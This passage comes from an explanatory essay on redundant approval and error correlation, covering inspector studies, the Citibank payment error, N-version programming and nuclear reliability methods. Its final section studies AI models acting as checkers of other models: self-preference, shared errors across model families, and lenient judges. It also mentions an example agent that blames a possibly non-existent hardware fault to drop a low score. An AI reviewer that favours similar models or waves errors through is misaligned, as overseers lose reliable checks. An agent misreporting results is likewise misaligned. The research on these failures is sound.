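| Nonblinded: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Nonblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors who saw marks spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but it is unclear whether this was social loafing, which means working less than one would alone. They spent 7.0 seconds, which is not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew that someone would see their work. Cymek planned a sample large enough to detect large differences between groups, so the study could have missed a moderate amount of loafing.

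The pairs did well in both experiments. In the blinded one, where two strangers could not see each other's work, their 71% detection rate beat the 64% expected from two independent people who each performed like someone working alone. That doesn't mean their errors complemented each other, because individual inspectors in the pairs also found somewhat more than people working alone, although that difference was not significant. Given the inspectors' own detection rates, the multiplication rule for independent checks, which dual sign-off relies on, predicts 1 − (0.50 × 0.54) = 73%, close to what the pairs achieved.

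The nonblinded experiment tested whether priming makes people overlook what the first inspector overlooked, but not whether it makes them accept a wrong answer. The scripted partner sometimes left a target unmarked but never marked a harmless spot. The nurse who hears "10.5 mg for 21 kg" is at risk of accepting a wrong answer, which may well be the worse problem. The 67% for nonblinded pairs also needs careful interpretation, because Cymek combined the second inspectors with real first inspectors whose marks they had not seen.

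### Experiments in which people did loaf

Cymek and Manzey (2022) found a clearer result in earlier experiments, where participants in a simulated chemical plant handled three tasks at once, including quality control. When partners could not see each other's ratings, neither the first nor the second inspector loafed. But when second inspectors could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects. The pairs still found more defects than individuals did.

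Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain why loafing was much stronger there than in the mammogram task. The setups also differed in other ways, such as whether the partner marked an exact spot or only raised a general alert, so this explanation remains a guess.

The first inspector's reliability also affects how well the second one checks. Cymek reports that in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In Bertović's (2016) study of materials testing, some second inspectors heard that their partner was highly experienced but could see that the partner found only 66% of the flaws. They did as well as inspectors who had heard nothing about the partner's experience. Seeing a colleague's mistakes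 seems to matter more than hearing about their reputation. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an approver has least reason to investigate when the requester is competent and trustworthy.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether the same thing happens when the first inspector is a machine. Forty-two students looked for defects on images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot arm that supposedly inspected the boards first. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly and missed five near the end. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, a miss rate of 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34%. Both groups spent about the same time and uncovered about the same area of the images. Cymek and colleagues think that people working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention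 to what they saw. If so, records of how long an approver had a file open would not reveal the problem.

With only five defects per person, this is weak evidence, and the difference would have just missed significance on a two-sided test. Even a weakened check can be useful. Provided people left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and the person together missed about 1.7 of 96 defects, or 2%, compared with about 20% for people working alone.

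Results are worst when people share a monitoring task at the same time. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who shared cross-checking of an automated system each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they stopped loafing and pairs did better than one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people who shared the task cross-checked less, and that expecting feedback reduced the effect.

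The experiments agree more about blinding than about loafing in general. Nobody loafed in the blinded sequential experiments, while the effect of seeing the first result ranged from unclear to large. But hiding the first result did not improve the pairs' performance in Cymek's 2024 experiments, where detection rates in the last quarter were 70% with blinding and 67% without. In real breast screening, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that detection was marginally better when the second radiologist did not see the first one's reading, but false alarms were slightly more common. The case for independent checks is plausible, but the direct evidence is still modest.

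### Can a second check make things less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Engineers who install a backup part can assume that the other part's presence won't change how it works. But people who know that others share their job may each leave the work to someone else, which Sagan calls social shirking.

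Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a published reply, gives the numbers in Sagan's illustration. A single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn shows how much depends on that assumption by multiplying each guard's chance by 0.85 instead. If each guard's individual chance is e, the chance that at least one of n guards succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives:

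| Guards | No shirking | Minus 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Times 0.85 per added guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0% | 91% |

Bunn points out that there are no public data on how strong these effects are. The row for two guards matters most for dual sign-off, and there two guards do better than one even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption. Shirking alone would make two guards worse than one only if it cut each guard's chance of success from 75% to below 50%.

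The experiments mostly point the same way. When people inspect one after the other, the share of errors that they catch is

d₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂,

where d₁ is the first inspector's detection rate and d₂ is the second inspector's rate on whatever the first one missed. A lazy second inspector makes d₂ small, but the total cannot fall below d₁. The pair does worse than a person alone only if the first inspector relaxes too, or if the second undoes something the first got right. In the sequential experiments, first inspectors did not relax. Shared monitoring came closer to Sagan's prediction, but the loss of effort only cancelled the benefit of the second person and did not reverse it. These were short laboratory sessions, though, and people may behave differently after years of signing the same form.

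The case in which nurses wrongly reassured a worried colleague is a more direct example of harm. A nurse working alone might have acted on her doubt. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats every error that a checker notices as caught.

Sagan's argument about common-mode errors, single faults that disable every component, applies less directly to approvals. An extract in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* contains his example of an aircraft with several engines. He assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as a fire, destroy the other engines as well. If each engine fails with probability p, and the aircraft can fly on one, the chance of losing all power is

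1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ.

With p set at an exaggerated 10%, this is 10% for one engine, 8.2% for two and 11.5% for three, so a second engine helps a little but a third makes things worse. An extra armed guard with access to the site is like an extra engine, because a disloyal guard can do damage alone. An extra approver usually cannot, because a payment that needs two signatures will not be made with only one.

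Sagan also worries that people take greater risks when they believe a backup will save them. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a booster rocket joint that had two rubber seals, called O-rings. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer, Thiokol, supported a delay because of the cold. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch on time or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, to an engineering culture that had come to accept unusual risks.

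None of the inspection experiments can test this part of the argument, because participants could not choose a riskier course. *How a System Backfires*, by Ghaffarzadegan, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms for a growing guard force. Shirking wasted effort. Extra risk-taking left the system vulnerable but did not by itself make adding guards backfire, whereas common-mode errors, in the form of infiltrators among the guards, did. A simulation can show only what follows from its equations, but the combination of risk-taking and common-mode errors resembles Sagan's account of Challenger, in which managers relied on the second O-ring to back up the first, but the cold had stiffened both.

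## When requester and approver make the same mistake

People who check each other's work can all miss the same error if they share a false belief. This happened at Citibank in August 2020, when three people approved a payment that the bank didn't intend to make.

Citibank handled loan payments for the cosmetics company Revlon and was supposed to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million in principal, most of which was not due for another three years.

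### Three approvals at Citibank

The interest payment was part of a restructuring of Revlon's loans. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank's software, Flexcube, required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loans in full, then route the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan* explains that the user had to select three lines on the screen to do this: PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. Whoever entered the payment selected only PRINCIPAL.

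Citibank required three people to approve such a payment. According to the trial court's opinion, a contractor in India entered this one, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed that the PRINCIPAL setting alone would keep the money inside the bank, although the software manual listed all three settings as required.

The people handling the payment were in two countries, and any of them could have stopped it. But they shared a mistaken belief and looked at the same screen, which showed the principal going to an internal account. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount. Some money was supposed to leave, so the warning looked normal.

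The second and third person saw settings that someone else had already chosen, which may have primed them to accept those settings. But an independent check would probably not have helped, because anyone with the same belief would have chosen the same settings on a blank screen. A fourth approver who shared the belief would have signed too. Displaying the total about to leave the bank, roughly $902 million, could have exposed the error even to someone who knew nothing about Flexcube.

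Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. The trial court ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

### How often both parties are wrong

The first section multiplied error rates, which assumes that the errors are independent. A more general formula drops this assumption. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses it for two AI models that judge the same claims, but it applies equally to people.

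Let p₁ be the share of cases that the requester gets wrong, and p₂ the share that the approver would get wrong when judging the same cases alone. For each case, let E₁ be 1 if the requester is wrong and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ in the same way for the approver. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the false approval rate. By the definition of covariance, that average is

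p₁p₂ + Cov(E₁, E₂).

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Substituting gives

false approval rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected if the two parties erred independently. The second is the extra overlap because they tend to err on the same cases, and it is zero when ρ is 0.

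The formula fits decisions with only two possible answers, such as whether a claim is true. If there are many ways to be wrong, it gives an upper limit, because two people may both err but give different answers, and their disagreement would reveal a problem.

With the error rates from the first section, 10% for the requester and 5% for the approver, the results are:

| Error correlation (ρ) | False approval rate | Share of the requester's errors that the approver misses |
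|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5% | 50% |

The requester and approver cannot both be wrong more often than the approver alone is wrong, so the false approval rate cannot exceed 5%. At that rate, the requester makes every error the approver makes. The correlation between their errors is then 0.69 rather than 1, because the requester also makes errors that the approver does not. An organization that has measured both error rates but not how often the errors coincide therefore knows its false approval rate only to within a factor of ten.

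The correlation can also be negative. Here a value of about −0.08 would bring the false approval rate down to zero, meaning the approver would catch every mistake the requester makes. An organization would like this from an approver, but keeping the two people apart isn't enough to produce it, because the approver has to be strong where the requester is weak.

### Accuracy can matter more than difference

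Choosing a more accurate approver can reduce false approvals more than choosing one who thinks less like the requester. In the case above, where ρ is 0.3, the formula gives a false approval rate of 2.5%. An equally accurate approver who thinks less like the requester, lowering ρ to 0.2, would reduce the rate to 1.8%. Keeping ρ at 0.3 but cutting the approver's error rate from 5% to 2% would reduce it to 1.5%. Even if the requester shared every error of this more accurate approver, the rate would be only 2%.

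Approvers who differ from the requester sometimes make more mistakes. Someone from another field might get 15% of cases wrong, even if their errors have a correlation of just 0.1 with the requester's. The false approval rate would then be 2.6%, slightly higher than at the start. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI, where pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

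ρ depends on how accurate two people are as well as on whether they think alike. If the requester makes every error the approver makes, ρ is 0.69 when the approver errs on 5% of cases but only 0.43 when the approver errs on 2%. The drop reflects the second approver's greater accuracy, since neither approver makes an error that the requester would avoid. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide ρ by the highest value that the two error rates allow, which makes pairs easier to compare.

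### Correlation without any contact

The three people at Citibank held the same false belief. Two people can also get the same cases wrong without sharing a manual, a teacher or a screen, because some cases are hard for nearly everyone.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed shared mistakes in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task. The programs run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. For each input, they define θ as the proportion of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it. For dual sign-off, θ can stand for the share of competent staff who would get a given case wrong.

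Suppose an organization picks two people at random and lets them work without contact. On a case of difficulty θ, each of them errs with probability θ. Nothing connects their work, so both err with probability θ². The false approval rate is the average of θ² over all cases, written E[θ²]. Someone who assumes independence would instead square the average error rate and get E[θ]². The variance of θ links the two:

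Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − 2E[θ]E[θ] + E[θ]² = E[θ²] − E[θ]².

Rearranging gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Two people drawn from the same pool err together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often whenever cases differ in difficulty. The excess equals the variance, across cases, in the chance that someone from the pool errs, and a variance is never negative.

For example, suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with 1% of staff getting each one wrong, and 10% are hard, with 41% getting each one wrong. The average error rate is

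0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.41 = 0.05, or 5%.

Independence predicts that two people will both err on 0.05² = 0.25% of cases. The real figure is

0.90 × 0.01² + 0.10 × 0.41² ≈ 0.0169, or 1.7%.

The requester and approver are both wrong almost seven times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, although the two never spoke. If one of them gets a case wrong, there is an 82% chance that it is a hard one, which makes the other much more likely to get it wrong too. Comparing this with the false approval formula shows that when both error rates equal E[θ], the correlation ρ is Var(θ) divided by E[θ](1 − E[θ]). Here that is 0.0144 / 0.0475, or about 0.3, so uneven difficulty alone can produce a moderate correlation.

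A third signature helps less than one would hope. If three people erred independently, they would all be wrong on 0.0125% of cases, but in this example they are all wrong on 0.69%, about 55 times as many.

Eckhardt and Lee also prove that errors are independent only if every case is equally difficult, apart from cases that never come up in practice. A low average error rate is therefore not evidence of independence. If nearly everyone handles 99% of cases correctly and struggles with the rest, errors will be rare but strongly correlated. Eckhardt and Lee consider constant difficulty unlikely in most applications, and it seems at least as unlikely for loan files or experiment logs.

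To show how misleading the wrong assumption could be, they made up a plausible pattern of difficulty, since nobody had the data to estimate a real one. The average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed independence would calculate that five programs were enough to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under this pattern it would take 17.

Their result assumes that both people come from the same pool. If the requester and the approver come from different pools, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the same reasoning gives

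E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative if the cases that are hard for one group are easy for the other. An accountant and an engineer reviewing the same construction budget might come close to this, but two accountants from different firms probably would not.

Better training can also change how much the two people's errors overlap. It may first remove the errors only a few people make and leave those almost everyone makes, which would lower the error rate but make the remaining errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs during debugging. Fewer errors are still welcome, but the benefit of the second person then shrinks relative to what we would expect if the two people erred independently.

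### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same description. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, a realistic task for software that must not fail.

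Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and had them ask questions by e-mail so that nobody would get extra hints in conversation. They used a description that earlier researchers had tested for ambiguities, and gave each student 15 worked examples for finding bugs. A program then had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the same errors from all of them.

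Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests elsewhere. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed just under 1% of the tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence by a very large statistical margin. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 tests, and eight failed on two of them.

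Some pairs of programs reached the ceiling in the false approval formula, because the worse program failed every test that the better one failed. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed all of those and 613 others. By chance, they would have been expected to share fewer than one failure. Comparing their results as simply right or wrong would never have exposed an error by the better program.

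#### Different errors that strike the same cases

Some of the students had made the same mistake. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot one of the two possibilities. One of the resulting programs failed 231 tests and another failed 37, and the first failed every test that the second did.

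However, a shared misconception does not always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works with exact numbers but not with the rounded ones in this task. This mistake made their programs fail on between 71 and 206 tests, but it made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times.

Knight and Leveson later reported that many of the joint failures came from errors that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. This fits the difficulty model, in which two people can fail together without making the same mistake, as long as both have trouble with the same cases. Asking staff what they believe is therefore an unreliable way to judge their independence, since two people may get the same request wrong for different reasons.

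Even the student with the most experience programming real-time systems made several of the same errors as others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

#### How much the second program helped

The joint failure counts allow a rough estimate of how much a second program helped. The average program failed on about 702 of the million tests. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two programs failed together on about 13, compared with 0.4 if their failures had been independent. A second program would therefore have cut undetected failures by a factor of at least 54. The factor could be higher because two programs that both fail may give different wrong answers, which would expose the failure. A factor of 54 is a large improvement, but it is far below the roughly 1,900 expected if failures were independent.

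When failures are rare, even a small correlation can greatly increase how often two programs fail together. Another pair, again with one program from each university, had a correlation of only about 0.22, but both programs failed on 325 of the same tests, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. With the 10% and 5% error rates from the earlier example, the same correlation would increase joint errors only about fourfold.

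#### The dispute over the experiment

The results drew strong criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. It is an angry paper by one side, so the critics' case may be stronger than it appears there.

The critics mainly objected that careful development would have removed most of the shared errors before testing. They pointed out that the students had written the programs as coursework, without a common development method, and that each program had to pass only 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson answered that the programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, but conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair because the UCLA test cases may have been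 harder.

The critics also objected that the task was too small to leave much room for different solutions. The Virginia and Irvine students had worked from six pages of instructions, while a later UCLA study used 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document left programmers fewer choices, because it prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results. This seems a fair point, and it applies to approvers too. A detailed checklist may make each approver more accurate, but it also leads them all to review a request in the same way.

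The critics also cited the UCLA study's finding that only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical to a fault in another program. But as the straight-line and cosine examples show, counting identical faults is different from counting joint failures. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

A larger, NASA-led study probably did the most to settle the matter. The team collected 20 programs from four universities, using a method close to that of the UCLA study. According to Knight and Leveson, the team included one of their critics and still found that failures were not independent. Nobody had shown in a controlled comparison that a better development process reduces shared failures. The critics could still be right that it does, but that would not justify assuming that failures are independent.

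Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one small program, though people sometimes attribute broader claims to them. They argued that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless.

#### A repeat with AI coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 AI models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and among the other 21, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same tests.

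The most common error was again in geometry. The task sometimes requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs by different agents in different languages contained this same error.

Ron and colleagues emphasize that majority votes among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain seems to come from outvoting a single bad program with 10,469 failures. The remaining programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting works well against one unusually poor contributor, but it does little about an error that most contributors share.

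### Dependence levels in nuclear safety

In all of these experiments, someone knew the right answers and could count joint failures. Counting becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for extremely reliable systems, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with people, since they need to estimate how often two operators would both make an error during an accident that has never happened.

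The standard approach comes from the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278), which Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The handbook defines five levels of dependence between two human actions. For each level, it gives a formula for the probability that the second person fails once the first has failed. The formulas use N, the probability that the second person fails if the first person's failure has no bearing on it.

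Suppose again that a requester gets 10% of cases wrong and that the approver's miss rate would be 5% without any dependence (N = 0.05):

| Dependence | Formula | Approver's miss rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 5.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

For moderate dependence, the calculation is (1 + 6 × 0.05)/7 = 1.3/7 = 0.186. Multiplying by the requester's 10% gives 1.9%.

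In each of the three middle formulas, the second person fails automatically in a fixed share of cases because the first did, and fails with the usual probability N in the rest. The fixed share is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. Even a perfect approver (N = 0) would therefore miss 5%, 14% or 50% of the requester's errors. This limits the earlier argument for accuracy, because a more accurate approver helps a lot when both parties judge a case separately but much less when the approver tends to go along with the requester.

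The false approval rate for high dependence, 5.3%, is above the 5% ceiling from the earlier formula because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The ceiling assumes that the approver errs on 5% of cases in total, a rate taken from people who worked separately. In the handbook, the requester's failure can prime the approver to fail on cases that the approver would have got right alone, as with the nurse who accepts the wrong weight from a colleague.

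The fractions for these levels, 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, are expert judgements, chosen as reasonable round values rather than estimated from data on pairs of workers. The analyst must also judge which level fits, for instance from how close together in time and place the two people act and whether they rely on the same information. Choosing "high" instead of "moderate" almost triples the estimated false approval rate. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) still describes dependence between human actions as a critical source of uncertainty.

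The five levels also cannot express negative dependence, in which one person's error makes the next person's success more likely. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) discusses this possibility. A visible mistake by the requester could have this effect by making the approver suspicious.

Citibank's payment shows how much the choice of level can change the estimate. An analyst in July 2020 might have chosen zero dependence because the process involved three people in two countries. With the same 10% and 5% error rates, the estimate would have been one wrong payment in 4,000, the first section's figure for two approvers. An analyst who knew that all three misunderstood the same setting would have chosen complete dependence for this type of payment and estimated one in ten, 400 times as many.

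Under newer NRC guidance, analysts consider how a first failure changes the context of later actions. That suits a primed check, but it fits Citibank less well, because the second and third person's belief about the PRINCIPAL setting did not come from the first person's error. To detect dependence that comes from a shared belief, someone would have had to ask each person separately how the software worked, or test them on a payment with a known answer.

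## Why one AI model often misses another's errors

Nuclear analysts have to judge how strongly one operator's error depends on another's, because nobody can stage the same accident thousands of times. AI models are easier to study because researchers can give hundreds of them the same 12,000 questions and count how often any two both get one wrong. This happens often, for several reasons.

In the earlier example, an agent wants to drop one low score out of 20 and blames a hardware fault. If there was no fault and the agent misread a harmless warning in the log, an approving agent that runs on the same model may misread the warning in the same way. So may a different model that learned about such warnings from the same web pages. An approver that would have read the log correctly on its own may accept that there was a fault after seeing the requester's confident explanation. Some approvers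 accept nearly everything. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, switching to another company's model won't help if that model also approves nearly everything.

### The same model in both roles

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently the second time. A second copy of the model can therefore catch some of the first copy's errors, but not those the model makes every time.

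*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error for 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, it finds almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.03) between the remaining errors in two answers from the same model. Repeated answers scatter independently around an average, but that average may be far off. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows that a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while its random noise falls to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's verdicts become steadier without becoming much more accurate, which could easily mislead someone who takes steadiness as a sign of quality.

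Models also seem to benefit least from checking their own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models solve problems from nine benchmarks and then judge their own solutions and those of other models. They measured the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the solutions it accepts minus the accuracy of all solutions. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

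Models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from checking others in their family, such as a smaller model from the same developer, and most from checking other families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models have little left to gain because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 outputs but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check of the same kind may well miss the errors that the first one missed.

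A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, where any checker of similar ability would struggle. Its failure to catch many of those errors therefore doesn't prove that it favors its own answers.

### Do models favor their own answers?

The same complication affects research on self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to rate its own output higher than it deserves. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models' preference for their own answers is often justified, because those answers are better. But when a judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to pick their own.

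*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer by an equally capable model. If the rates are 60% and 50%, only the 10-point difference counts as self-preference, and the rest reflects how hard the question is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, controls for answer quality by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other models.

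These controls matter more for deciding whether models are biased than for choosing an approver, because a wrong request that passes does the same damage whether the approver recognized its own style or the question was hard.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges favored their own outputs even when they graded programming tasks against objective criteria. The bias was worse when judges compared two answers side by side. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced it. Longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference in the 2025 paper, but more reasoning effort made no difference on the instruction-following test in the 2026 paper.

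### Different models, similar mistakes

An approver model from another company would avoid self-preference, but it can still share the first model's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

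When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face data, the figures were 42% and 13%. The false approval formula gives only an upper limit when there are many ways to be wrong, and these figures help estimate the actual rate. If requester and approver are both wrong on 2.5% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, then 1.5% of all cases pass as agreement and the other 1% show up as a disagreement.

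In the Hugging Face data, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Different brands are weak evidence that two models differ. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

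Some of the agreement may come from the tests rather than from similarities between the models. Test writers include tempting wrong options, which would attract even unrelated models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error, which would make accurate models look especially alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how an AI judge's similarity to another model affects its marking of that model's answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without using an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted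 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model got 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model got 51%.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges in their study gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The link held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

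#### Newer measurements

Both studies appeared in 2025 and describe models that developers have since replaced. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is more recent. Among its 15 models from nine families, errors on a mixed set of questions had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Models from the same developer still made more similar errors, but the difference was small.

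Chen then tested 67 AI models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%.

Correlations between pairs of reviewers don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three reviewers each err on half of all cases, and any two of them both err on a quarter, as would happen if their errors were independent. All three could still err together on a quarter of cases, or on none. An organization that wants to know how often its whole panel fails has to count those failures directly.

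Forecasting is closer to research judgment than answering exam questions is, because the answer is not yet in any textbook. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is probably less striking than it looks. If two sensible forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points, although neither made a mistake the other could have corrected. The human figures also come from separate research, where the outcomes may have been more or less surprising.

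Models trained by different companies can still share a source of error. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared failures even among models without a common ancestor, and suggests that similar training signals and alignment methods may be responsible. The study of small models mentioned above also found no detectable difference in error correlation between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Across all pairs, the correlation was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values.

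### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs, and their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.391.

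The formula for the effective number of reviewers comes from the variance of an average. Suppose k reviewers' errors each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation φ. The sum of their errors has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, so the variance of the average is

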